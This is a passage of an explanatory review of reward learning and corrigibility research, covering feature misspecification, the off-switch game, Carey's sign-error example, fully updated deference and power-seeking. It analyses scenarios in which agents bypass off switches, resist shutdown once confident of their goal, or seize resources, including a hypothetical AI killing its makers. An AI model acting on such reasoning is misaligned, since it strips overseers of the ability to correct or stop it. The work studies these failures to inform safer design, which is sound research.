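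*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the opposite advice. It considers someone who steers an assistive arm with a joystick and cannot help spilling at least three-quarters of a cup of coffee. If the robot assumes the person could have made any movement, it concludes they wanted to spill the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot instead compares the demonstration with similar or clumsier movements, most of which spill more, and infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright. They prove that, for a person who always picks their best available option, a robot that assumes too many options can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that assumes too few will at worst learn nothing.

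The two papers also disagree about how assuming too few options affects a robot's confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that it makes the robot underconfident, but in Freedman and colleagues' simulations such robots tended to be overconfident. This is probably because the proof assumes people make no mistakes, while the simulated robots used the noisily rational model. Assuming a small set of options therefore doesn't reliably make a robot cautious. But both papers find serious harm when a robot assumes people had a better option than they really did, which is likely to be common with people who have trouble controlling a robot arm.

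### The price of extra features

Milli and colleagues drew every feature in their simulations independently, so an irrelevant feature could match a relevant one only by chance. Features in a real room often go together, so in this respect the simulations understate the problems that surplus features can cause.

Suppose an apple lies beside the laptop in every demonstration, so the arm is always almost equally far from both. The demonstrations then give information only about the sum of the two weights. If the prior treats the two features alike, the posterior mean splits the weight equally between them. When someone later moves the apple, the robot gives the laptop half the weight it should and avoids the apple unnecessarily. With four irrelevant objects beside the laptop, the laptop gets a fifth of the weight. More demonstrations help only if the objects' positions relative to the laptop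 change.

A robot with a feature for the apple but none for the laptop would do worse, because it would put all the weight on the apple and could never correct this. Having too many features is therefore still better than having too few, although extra features can also do harm.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tested a similar case with a cup next to a laptop. They gave several learning methods examples of an arm moving away from the laptop. Every method learned to avoid the area where the cup and laptop had been, and none learned to avoid the laptop itself. The researchers then kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop. From these examples, a model that used hand-built measurements of the arm's position relative to each object learned roughly the right feature. More flexible neural networks, which had to learn these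 relations, avoided too wide an area. The researchers produced all the examples themselves, so it is not yet known how well ordinary users would do.

Surplus features also use up people's time. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) built a robot that looks for features its teacher has neglected. If a feature varies little across demonstrations, the person was probably controlling it. If it varies a lot, the person either does not care about it or did not manage to attend to it, and the robot cannot tell which from demonstrations alone. Irrelevant features vary a lot too, so a robot with a long list of features would waste questions on them. It would also have more possibilities to weigh, because the method considers every subset of features that the person might have neglected. Four features have 16 subsets, eight have 256 and twenty have about a million.

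To address this, they had a language model, GPT-5.2, discard the irrelevant features before the robot looked for neglected ones. They also tested how the robot should ask for help, in a study where 12 people gave a real robot arm extra demonstrations. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about, the reward of the behaviour it learned rose by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without saying why, and by 0.016 when it showed people what it had learned before they gave more demonstrations. These changes are small, but they suggest that more data does not necessarily help if people do not know what to demonstrate. The robot always named the right feature in this study, but it might not in practice.

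### Robots that revise their features

Instead of starting with a long list of features, a robot can add features when its current ones fail. The robot in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* does this when its estimate of β is low. To teach it to avoid a laptop, a person moves the arm from above the laptop to somewhere safe a few times. A neural network then learns a feature whose value falls along each of these movements. Because the person teaches the missing feature separately, the robot does not have to work it out from demonstrations of the whole task.

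Repeatedly adding features can produce a bloated list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that also broadens and removes features. If a user says not to spill coffee on their laptop, FLEX can add distance from the laptop as a feature, broaden that feature to cover all electronics, and drop a feature about a bowl that no longer matters. A language model makes these decisions, and the robot then learns the weights from demonstrations.

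The paper compares FLEX with an earlier method that only adds features, using simulated navigation tasks scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The earlier method scored 1.00 when the only problem was a missing feature, and 0.95 when it was a surplus one. It scored 0.59 when an existing feature was too specific, and also when one feature was missing and another was surplus. The scenarios differed, so the scores do not isolate the effect of each fault. They do suggest that one surplus feature may reduce performance only slightly by itself, as Milli and colleagues would predict, and that the right feature at the wrong level of generality can reduce it a lot.

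Removing a feature is risky, because the robot can't learn about it unless something puts it back. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a less drastic method, in which a robot learns from demonstrations and then asks people to choose between pairs of movements. The robot keeps what it learned about the features that people demonstrated well and discards what it learned about the ones they neglected. For features that a language model labels irrelevant, it uses a prior concentrated near zero, because any weight they got from the demonstrations probably reflects a spurious correlation. In simulations with few questions, this prior did up to 30.8% better than the standard method.

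If the prior puts a feature's weight near zero, evidence can still change the robot's estimate, at least in principle. But the robot can also tell people which features to concentrate on when they answer its questions. It then assumes that they ignored all the others, so it learns nothing from their answers about the features that the language model dismissed. If the language model was wrong to dismiss a feature, the robot's estimate of that feature's weight stays near zero however many of these questions people answer.

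## The off-switch game: when uncertainty makes a robot defer

A person can still switch off a robot that misreads their push, but only if the robot lets them. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable its switch, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argue that a value learner has a reason to leave the switch alone. Their proof concerns a very simple game, and whether it applies to a given robot depends on which reward functions that robot considers possible.

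### The gain from waiting

A robot has a plan that is worth U to a human. The human knows U. The robot shares the human's objective but has only a probability distribution over U. It can bypass the off switch and carry out the plan, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also tell the human its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

A rational human stops the plan if U is negative and otherwise allows it. Waiting therefore earns U or 0, whichever is larger. A robot that doesn't wait has to choose between them without knowing U, so the gain from waiting is

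E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The plan's expected worth E[U] equals B − H, where B = E[max(U, 0)] is its average benefit and H = E[max(−U, 0)] is its average harm. Waiting is worth B on average. If B is larger than H, the robot would otherwise have acted, so by waiting it gains H, the harm that the human prevents. If H is larger, the robot would otherwise have switched itself off, so by waiting it gains B. The gain from waiting is therefore the smaller of B and H. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad, even if it is 99% sure that the plan is good.

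The robot gains from waiting only because the human's choice depends on U. If the switch were pressed at random, waiting would yield some fraction of E[U] on average, which can never exceed the larger of E[U] (from acting) and 0 (from switching off).

### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. The robot waits if e is below 0.4.

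Now suppose the robot's hypothesis space contains only +10 and +2, with the same probabilities. Acting is worth 6.8 and waiting is worth 6.8(1 − e), so the robot bypasses the human if she has any chance of making a mistake. The robot is uncertain about its reward, but the plan is good under every candidate, so the human can only change the outcome by stopping a good plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of U waits only for a perfectly rational human, and the same argument covers a robot that is certain only of U's sign. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch.

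More generally, if the robot would otherwise act, it waits when

e < H ÷ (B + H)

Deference therefore depends on how much harm the candidates predict, rather than how much they disagree. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a software assistant must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, booking is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. The two ranges are equally wide, but by the formula above, the assistant defers with the lower range as long as Alice's error rate is below about 31%, and with the higher range only if it is below 1.2%. If her error rate were 2%, a booking in the higher range would still have an expected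 worth of about 2.8 after she refused it, so the assistant would book the room whatever she said.

Adding one unlikely but very bad candidate can change this by making the assistant more willing to defer. If we give a 1% probability to the booking being worth −1,000 to Alice, and scale down the other probabilities in the higher range to make room, the assistant asks first at any error rate below about 21%.

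Neth also points out that all this assumes the robot maximizes expected reward. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can reasonably turn down free information because it might be misleading, so making a robot more cautious doesn't always make it more willing to ask.

### How much uncertainty to give a robot

Real people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also consider a noisily rational human, who lets the plan go ahead with probability

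π(U) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−βU))

where a higher β again means a more reliable human (their own β runs the other way). They assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². For such a distribution, a standard identity gives

E[U × π(U)] = μ E[π(U)] + σ² E[π′(U)]

where π′ is the slope of π. The left side is the worth of waiting. If μ is positive, the alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting it leaves

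gain from waiting = σ² E[π′(U)] − μ × P(the human switches the robot off)

The last term is what the robot would lose if it were switched off just as often but at random. The term before it is the value of the human's knowledge, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her choice responds to U.

Greater variance helps here partly because the formula uses a normal distribution, which always gives some probability to harm, however high its mean. The analysis therefore leaves out robots like the one that considers only +10 and +2.

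Exaggerating a robot's uncertainty so that it always defers can lower its reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received a noisy signal of what a customer wanted. Its reward was highest when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Beyond that point, more uncertainty gave the robot a stronger reason to wait but lowered its reward, because it made less use of what it knew about the customer. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

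Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal distribution and allow any belief about U and any pattern of human mistakes. They show that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics:

- the probability that the plan is good (U is at least zero)
- its average worth if it is good
- its average worth if it is bad
- the probability that the human allows a good plan
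- the probability that the human stops a bad one

The first three fix B and H. Write r for the probability that the human allows a good plan and s for the probability that she stops a bad one. Waiting is worth rB − (1 − s)H, and it beats acting when

sH > (1 − r)B

The robot waits for the human if the harm she prevents exceeds the benefit she blocks. In the example with +10 and −10, B is 6 and H is 4. A human who stops every bad plan but also half the good ones prevents 4 in harm and blocks 3 in benefit, so the robot waits for her. It also waits for a human who stops only a tenth of the bad plans, if she never stops a good one.

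The result also limits how much a broader hypothesis space can increase deference. Adding a thousand candidate reward functions leaves H at zero if they all rate the plan as good, even if they disagree about how good it is. The robot then waits only if it believes that the human never stops a good plan.

The human in these games always knows what the plan is worth to her. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the machine each see only part of the situation, which gives the machine new reasons to disable the switch. A rational machine always defers to a better-informed human and never to a less informed one.

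Repeating the game can also give the robot a reason not to switch off. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an essay on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, considers a game of 100 rounds in which the robot has two possible plans. If the human responds to the first plan by telling the robot to switch off, the robot does better to stay on, do nothing for the rest of that round, and propose the second plan in the next. The essay fixes this by letting the human answer "wait", so that an order to switch off means neither plan is any good. But the fix still depends on the human not making mistakes, and she is more likely to make them when judging long, complicated plans.

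### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming mistake could produce a robot whose plan is good according to every reward function it considers.

In Carey's game, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human tells the robot which action to take, but the robot decides for itself. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot believe the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot then thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than the safe action, so it takes the risky one whatever the human orders.

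In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. The human loses 50 in each of these games, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. In the other 95%, she can earn at most 2 per game, which raises the average by at most 1.9, so she expects to lose overall whatever she does.

Carey then adds an off switch that the human can use after the robot has started on the risky course but before any harm occurs. Being off is worth 0, and the faulty robot still expects 2 or 54 from carrying on, so the switch doesn't help. The robot assumes that the human occasionally makes random mistakes, and it treats the order to shut down as one. It is uncertain about θ, it updates on the human's orders, and its prior over θ is correct, but its hypothesis space contains no reward function under which it should stop.

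If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can get an expected payoff of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting the robot down if it starts the risky one anyway. This strategy yields 1 if the robot works and 0 if it is faulty. She can raise her expected payoff to about 1.45 by ordering the risky action when θ is 0 and using the first strategy only when θ is 1.

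The protection disappears if the robot can take a route on which the switch doesn't work. A faulty robot takes that route because it knows that the human might otherwise shut it down. Carey considers two ways to discourage this. The first is to give the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then working robots shut down too, so the game has no value. The second is to make the reward for shutting down equal to what the robot expected to get by carrying on. This works if the detour gives the robot slightly less reward than staying on course, but fails if it gives slightly more, for instance because the robot can reuse the switch's parts.

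Carey argues that the guarantee in the off-switch game is no substitute for a working switch. To rely on it, designers would need a robot "uncertain about all things that could possibly matter", but reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable. They would have to approximate, and every approximation would have to be free of serious errors. Milli and colleagues' trial period tests for a bad model by checking whether it can account for the orders the robot receives. This test would miss a robot whose software confuses a good action with a bad one and always performs the bad one, because the robot would appear to predict the human's orders perfectly.

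Hadfield-Menell made a similar concession in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. He said that current inference methods could not track the kinds of uncertainty needed for a system advanced enough to be a threat, and that building today's systems as solutions to assistance games would not by itself meaningfully reduce that risk.

### What an override costs

Carey would prefer a small module, simple enough to verify, that shuts the robot down on command even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. The robot would also need a slight incentive to keep the module in place. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes a related approach by adding a separate shutdown instruction to an assistance game. The instruction acts as an emergency stop, and its utility doesn't depend on the robot's task.

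The main objection to a literal override is that it prevents a robot from disobeying mistaken orders, which could produce better results, as in the order-taking game that Milli and colleagues studied. Carey recognises a version of this problem. A robot that deferred whenever it was indifferent about shutting down would defer whenever shutdown was possible, which would defeat the purpose of making it autonomous.

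How much this matters depends on how much harm shutting down does. In the example with +10 and +2, always waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time lowers the robot's expected reward by 0.34, from 6.8 to 6.46. In Carey's game, a robot that ignores a single correct order loses 50. Being off is harmless in both games, so a wrong order to stop loses no more than the plan was worth. Wrongly stopping a car on a motorway or a machine keeping a patient alive would do more harm than that, so a simple override is much harder to defend in those cases.

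Carey and Everitt (2023) formalize the requirements for safe shutdown in *Human Control*. An obedient agent always shuts down when told to. A vigilant human gives the order whenever letting the agent continue would be worse than shutting it down. A cautious agent ensures that shutting it down would not leave the human below a neutral level of utility, so it cannot protect itself by becoming indispensable. They prove that an obedient, cautious agent that keeps the human vigilant has an expected benefit of at least zero.

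A value learner aims to shut down when the human's values call for it, whether or not she gives the order. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user's instruction, then does the opposite of what the user says, and still shuts down exactly when it should. If the user's values changed so that they simply wanted to be obeyed, the same behaviour would harm them. Carey and Everitt also offer an algorithm that imposes obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints. But vigilance and caution are defined by the human's true utility function, so applying the algorithm exactly would require already knowing what the value learner is trying to learn. In practice, designers would have to approximate the constraints, for example by having other AI systems debate a plan's merits in front of the human or by favouring actions with small or reversible effects.

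### Options that the human cannot rank

In the original game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only evidence about what she wants. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the human send information first. In their example, she compares risotto recipes that differ in how much butter they use. The robot uses her comparisons to estimate a utility function, then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep her usual one or let her choose.

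The main result still holds: if the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot defers only if it is uncertain about her utility. Benavoli and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. They conclude that designers should avoid learning methods that give no measure of uncertainty. This matters more if communication carries even a small penalty, because a robot that is certain then has a reason not to ask even a perfectly rational human.

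Another version of the model has a human who cannot tell two recipes apart if their utilities differ by less than some threshold. If the robot defers in such a case, either recipe could result, and the model subtracts a penalty for the imprecision. A robot that knows the utilities exactly then does better to decide for itself whenever the difference is below the threshold. An uncertain robot's choice depends on how it evaluates a set of possible outcomes. It defers less readily if it judges the set by its worst member than if it judges the set by its best.

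People may also have conflicting aims, such as a tastier dinner and a healthier one. Each candidate in the robot's hypothesis space is then a list of utilities, and the robot can rank two options only if one is at least as good on every utility and better on some. This weakens the single-utility guarantee that deferring to a rational human is always optimal for an uncertain robot. Benavoli and colleagues prove only that no other choice dominates deferring, so a robot that acts without asking may not be making a mistake by the model's standards. They expect robots with several utilities to defer more often in practice, since several are harder to estimate than one, but they don't test this.

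Their model assumes that the human and the robot both know the correct prior. They acknowledge that this is unlikely in real applications. The assumption also excludes errors like the one in Carey's game.

### Correcting a robot in one move

Even a complete hypothesis space and a perfectly rational human are not always enough. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot who take turns building a shape from four blocks. The person and robot have already stacked one block on another. The person wants either a low shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top.

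The person places the next block at the side. Someone who wanted the low shape would always do this, while someone who wanted the tall shape could place either block first and would do it half the time. If the robot's prior for the low shape is b, its posterior is

b ÷ (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling, because assuming the person is more rational cannot raise the posterior further. If b is below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2. When b is 0.2, for example, the ceiling is 1/3, so the robot places the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have been sure they wanted the tall shape and would have placed its block at the side. A person who wants the low shape therefore has no move that gets it.

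The maximum posterior probability can also fall as the robot considers more hypotheses. Suppose it considers n equally likely shapes, and either placement is a good next move for every shape except the low one. After seeing a block at the side, the robot can then assign the low shape a probability of at most 2/(n + 1), which is 67% with two shapes and 18% with ten.

The robot reaches these conclusions because it assumes that the person acts as if building alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead have it assume that the person chooses moves with the robot's reaction in mind. The person imagines a simpler robot that makes the inference above and chooses its own move with some noise. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. With b at 0.2 and a β of 1 for the imagined robot, a person who wants the tall shape expects about 1.76 from placing a block on top and 1.32 from placing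 it at the side, because a block at the side might lead the robot to put its own there too. A person who wants the low shape expects 0.68 from the side and −0.24 from the top, so each goal now has a different best move. If a fully rational person places a block at the side, a robot that knows this can be certain that they want the low shape, however small b is, as long as it isn't zero.

The noise in the imagined robot is essential. When b is below 1/3, an imagined robot that never made mistakes would complete the tall shape whichever move the person made, so someone who wanted the tall shape would have no reason to prefer either move. As the noise shrinks, the choice of move matters less, and a person has to be extremely reliable to make the better one.

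Lazarski and Fernández Fisac define a class of games, which they call action-separable, in which every goal has its own signalling moves and using them doesn't lower the person's reward. They prove that one round of this reasoning solves such a game optimally. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. They tested this by calculation on the block-building game, without human participants, so the test doesn't show whether people would choose their moves this way.

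The method also limits how many candidate goals the robot can consider. Each goal needs its own signalling move, so the person must have at least as many moves as there are goals. With two places to put a block, for example, one move can distinguish only two goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave the case in which several goals share a move to future work.

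## An agent that expects to learn its goal later

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes one plan, the human allows or stops it, and the game ends. An agent that stays in the world for longer could instead refuse to shut down, study people until it knows what they want, and then pursue that without them. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes this possibility in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. He argues against the hope that uncertainty about its goal will make an agent corrigible, which means willing to let people correct it or switch it off. A fully updated agent has learned everything it can from the evidence, so it has nothing left to gain by deferring.

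In the example, an agent gives equal probability to three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, and no single outcome is nearly the best for all of them. It believes that people know which one is right and would do fairly well by it if left to themselves. The agent starts to pursue U₁, sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button, and concludes that U₁ is wrong. It now gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each. It can pursue either of them, pursue their average, or shut down and leave the rest to people. Shutting down is better than pursuing the average if

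½U₂(a) + ½U₃(a) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

Here a is the outcome the agent would bring about by maximising the average, v₂ is what people would bring about if U₂ were the right function, and v₃ is what they would bring about if U₃ were. People may be much worse than the agent at achieving their aims and still do better in this comparison, because they would have the right aim.

### Why two goals may not be enough

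The argument for shutting down depends on how many goals the agent considers. Suppose there are n equally likely goals, and the value of each is simply the share of the agent's resources that goes to it. If the agent splits its resources into shares x₁ to xₙ, the expected value is

(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) ÷ n = 1/n

When an agent has n equally likely candidate goals and cannot learn any more, every split among them has the same expected value, 1/n. The agent hands over to people if h, the value they would then achieve on the true goal, is greater than 1/n. If h is 0.3, an agent with two candidate goals keeps control, because its own guess is worth 0.5. With ten candidates, its guess is worth only 0.1, so it hands over.

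Yudkowsky gives an example in which the only two candidate goals are paperclips and staples. A universe filled half with each would then probably score better on average than anything people would plausibly do. In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that there are a million things people could want, so even a very weak match between human efforts and the true goal would be enough for those efforts to score better than an even split.

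The number of candidates can mislead, though, if they are not equally likely. The agent then does best by spending everything on the most probable goal, and the threshold for h is that goal's probability. An agent that gives 50% to paperclips and divides the rest among a thousand other goals has the same threshold as the agent with two equally likely goals. The threshold also depends on whether the goals have diminishing returns. If each goal's value is the square root of its share of the resources, an even split among ten equally likely goals is worth 0.32, so the agent keeps control when h is 0.3. It would hand over only with twelve or more candidates.

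### Learning first

Now suppose the agent can stay on and watch people before it acts, and that doing so loses 5% of the achievable value but leads it to the right goal 95% of the time. This plan has an expected value of about 0.9 for any n, so the agent hands over only if h is above 0.9.

Learning is not much slower with a broader set of goals. If people answer yes-or-no questions truthfully, four questions are enough to pick out one goal from ten, and twenty are enough for one from a million. Meanwhile, the value of an immediate guess falls from a tenth to a millionth. The agent handed over because the broad set of goals made guessing a poor option, but that reason no longer applies when the agent can learn its goal instead of guessing.

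The off-switch game has the same weakness in another form. In that game, a robot ignores a fallible human if its plan is good under every candidate reward function. "Learn first, then act" is such a plan, because the agent expects it to be better than shutting down, whichever goal turns out to be the true one.

Alexander illustrates the danger with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, and is unsure only of the colour. Its makers try to shut it down, arguing that if it lets them carry on without it, they will at least use the right colour. The AI asks which colour that is. When they say red, it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

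An agent may also resist long before it has finished learning. If a good Bayesian reasoner could predict which way its beliefs would move, it would already have moved them. Yudkowsky argues that if the agent can foresee that the evidence will lead it to want to run things itself, it will act now to protect its ability to do so.

### Uncertainty that nothing can resolve

It is hard for designers to keep an agent deferential by making it believe that it can never find out which goal is right. In the model above, if people behaved the same way whatever the true goal was, their behaviour would amount to one fixed split of the resources, which is worth 1/n on average. An agent that expects them to do better than that must think their behaviour varies with the true goal, in which case it can learn the goal by watching them. The argument has a gap if the behaviour that reveals the goal would occur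 only once people were in charge, but an agent that can ask questions and run trials may not need to wait until then.

If the designers instead choose an uncertainty that has nothing to do with human behaviour and that no observation can settle, the agent has no reason to defer to people. Once it has learned what it can, it maximises the average of its candidate reward functions, as the cup-carrying robot did, but with probabilities that no longer change. That average is a fixed utility function, so the agent has the same reasons to protect itself as one that was certain of its goal from the start. It also has a reason to stop anyone from editing its list of candidates or its update rule, because the edited agent would end up maximising a different average.

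A contributor to the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* concludes that anyone hoping uncertainty will make an agent cautious should look at how much the agent expects to learn. This can be measured as the expected KL divergence between its future beliefs and its present ones. The amount eventually runs out, because with n equally likely goals the agent can expect to learn at most log₂ n bits in total about which is right. That is about 3.3 bits for ten goals and 20 for a million. A very broad hypothesis space therefore extends the cautious period only modestly, unless the evidence arrives slowly.

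Yudkowsky suggests that a real solution might need an agent that believes its own reasoning about its goal will reach the wrong conclusion, even after it takes that belief into account. This resembles Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose to be in. Yudkowsky wants shutting down to be the agent's only way out of such a situation, but doesn't know of a decision theory that would make it so.

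A less exotic idea is to tell the agent that the true goal may be too complicated for it to represent, but that people could later build a larger machine that can. If the agent assigns this a 70% probability, learning first is worth only about 0.27, and it hands over when h is 0.3. This works only as long as the agent cannot build the larger machine itself.

### Whether the resistance is a mistake

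Yudkowsky's argument is alarming because the agent ends up with the wrong goal, which can happen only if the right one was missing from its hypothesis space or if it interpreted the evidence badly. Suppose instead that the true utility function is one of the three candidates and the agent updates correctly. If it then concludes that people would do worse without it, it is right. People would lose by their own values if they switched it off, so its refusal does them no harm. An error in the agent's code could still make it wrong, but almost any way of building an AI carries that risk. On this reply, deference is not a separate problem from that of a misspecified prior, though there is also a practical worry that developers will select machines for how effectively they act rather than how accurate their beliefs are.

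Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, takes a similar view in the same discussion. He does not find fully updated deference very compelling, and his doubts about uncertain utility functions concern the earlier steps of finding a prior that is sure to include the truth and specifying how the agent should update it. If those problems were solved, he would be content with an agent that maximised expected utility, even though it would stop people from shutting it down and so would be what he calls "aligned but not corrigible".

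Alexander published an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley developed assistance games. Russell objects that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave zero probability to everything else. He adds that if the prior excludes the true goal but includes one close enough that maximising it gives people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would still be far better off than by their own efforts. He also points out that "keep observing" is itself a plan, so the agent should ask the human about it, as with any other plan, unless it is guaranteed to be harmless.

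Yudkowsky replies that the agent can stop investigating before it is certain of its goal. Once gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, it maximises the average of the reward functions it still considers possible. He worries that this average will be far from human values for any learning rule that anyone knows how to write down. He grants Russell that a rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves, so looking for one is progress. But people would need to switch the agent off only if the rule were flawed, and in that case they would be unable to.

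Alexander thinks the two disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. The robots that lacked a feature suggest that it could, because corrections only moved them from one wrong candidate reward function to another. Russell's 99.9% figure is reassuring only if small errors in the hypothesis space cause small losses once an agent starts to maximise, but the robot that dragged its cup along the table shows that the losses can be large.

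Many researchers did not expect to find a learning procedure that gives the right answer given unlimited evidence. They hoped to manage without one by building corrigible machines, which would accept correction. Even if fully updated deference is only another name for misspecification, it means that making a machine uncertain about its goal does not remove the need for such a procedure.

Uncertainty could still serve as a stopgap if machines remain far from having learned all they can, or if the science of human preferences improves quickly enough to keep each new prior good enough to act on. Designers could also try to teach an agent directly that people want to be able to correct it, which is much narrower than teaching it everything people value. But uncertainty is a poor defence against the worst outcomes. One of the easiest facts to learn about people is that they do not want to be killed,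 so an AI that killed them probably would not have done so because it was unsure.

### When the goal arrives at an unknown time

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) work out what an agent should do while it waits to learn its goal. In their version of an assistance game, the agent cannot learn anything by watching. At some point the human reveals the true reward function, which the agent then pursues. They compare this to a restaurant that prepares for a range of customers before anyone has ordered.

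Suppose the human has a probability p of revealing the reward at each step, and a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is below 1. Write V*(s, R) for the largest discounted total the agent could collect from state s if R were the true reward. Turner and colleagues prove that, until it hears from the human, the agent should act as if its reward in state s were

R′(s) = (1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V*(s, R)]

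and should discount each later step by (1 − p)γ. Both averages run over the agent's prior distribution of reward functions. The first is the average reward of being in s. The second measures how well placed the agent is in s to pursue whichever reward function turns out to be the true one.

The proof splits the agent's total reward into what it collects before the announcement and what it collects after. Before the announcement, the agent can do no better than collect average reward, because its behaviour cannot depend on a reward function it doesn't know. Afterwards, it collects V* from whatever state it is in. Weighting each possible moment of the announcement by its probability gives the formula, and the extra factor of 1 − p in the discount is the chance that the agent is still uninformed one step later. The problem therefore reduces to ordinary planning with a known reward, although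 problems with hidden information are usually very hard to compute. As p falls to zero, the second term disappears and the agent maximises average reward, like Yudkowsky's agent with nothing left to learn.

A small decision tree shows how the range of possible reward functions affects the agent's choice. A robot cook has one bag of flour, and its owner wants one of n equally likely dishes, each of which uses the whole bag. The robot can cook a dish now, which is worth 1 if it is the right dish and 0 otherwise. Or it can wait one step before cooking, with a 10% chance that the owner names the dish in the meantime, but the right dish is then worth only 0.8. The expected value is 1/n for cooking now and 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9/n) for waiting.

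| Candidate dishes | Cook now | Hold the flour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

With two or three candidates, the robot gambles on one. With four or more, it leaves the flour alone.

### Caution in one kitchen, theft in another

Holding the flour looks like caution only because doing nothing happens to keep the most options open. In a different kitchen, each dish needs its own ingredients, there are enough for three dishes, and the owner is certain to name the dish at the next step. The robot can wait, or it can empty the neighbours' pantries, which would let it cook anything but make the meal late.

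If the robot considers only the three dishes it can already make, waiting is worth 1 and raiding the pantries is worth 0.8, so it waits. If it considers ten dishes, waiting is worth 0.3 and raiding is still worth 0.8, so it raids them. None of the ten candidate reward functions includes a penalty for the neighbours' loss. If they all included a penalty above 0.5, the robot would stay at home, but adding more dishes to the list would never have this effect.

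Turner's (2022) thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that in a range of environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep options open and avoid deactivation, since an agent that is off can do very little. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an essay on MIRI's reasoning, similarly argues that an agent is more likely to achieve almost any single goal if it is powerful, has plenty of resources and is free to act. An agent that expects to learn its goal later has this incentive from all of its possible goals at the same time.

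Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent which shares its environment with people might prevent them from correcting it, or move too far away for them to reach it. Their theorem excludes these possibilities by assuming that nothing the agent does affects when the human reveals the reward. Under this assumption, the robot cook still learns its reward on schedule even if it is out of earshot, robbing the neighbours.

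One remedy is to penalise gains in ability as well as losses. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a task and a set of other reward functions drawn at random. After each action, it subtracts a penalty proportional to the absolute change in how well the agent could pursue those other rewards, compared with doing nothing. This rule would penalise the robot for emptying a pantry, just as it would for wasting the flour.

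Turner and colleagues tested AUP in two small grid worlds. In one, the quickest way to the goal pushes a crate irreversibly into a corner. In the other, the agent may bump into a person pacing back and forth. They scored each agent on the reward it collected in ten steps, plus the most it could collect afterwards once it learned the true reward. When the true reward valued the goal and penalised the side effect, AUP beat an agent that cared only about the goal by 472 points in the first world and 495 in the second. When they reversed the sign of that reward, AUP lost by only 2 points and 20 points.

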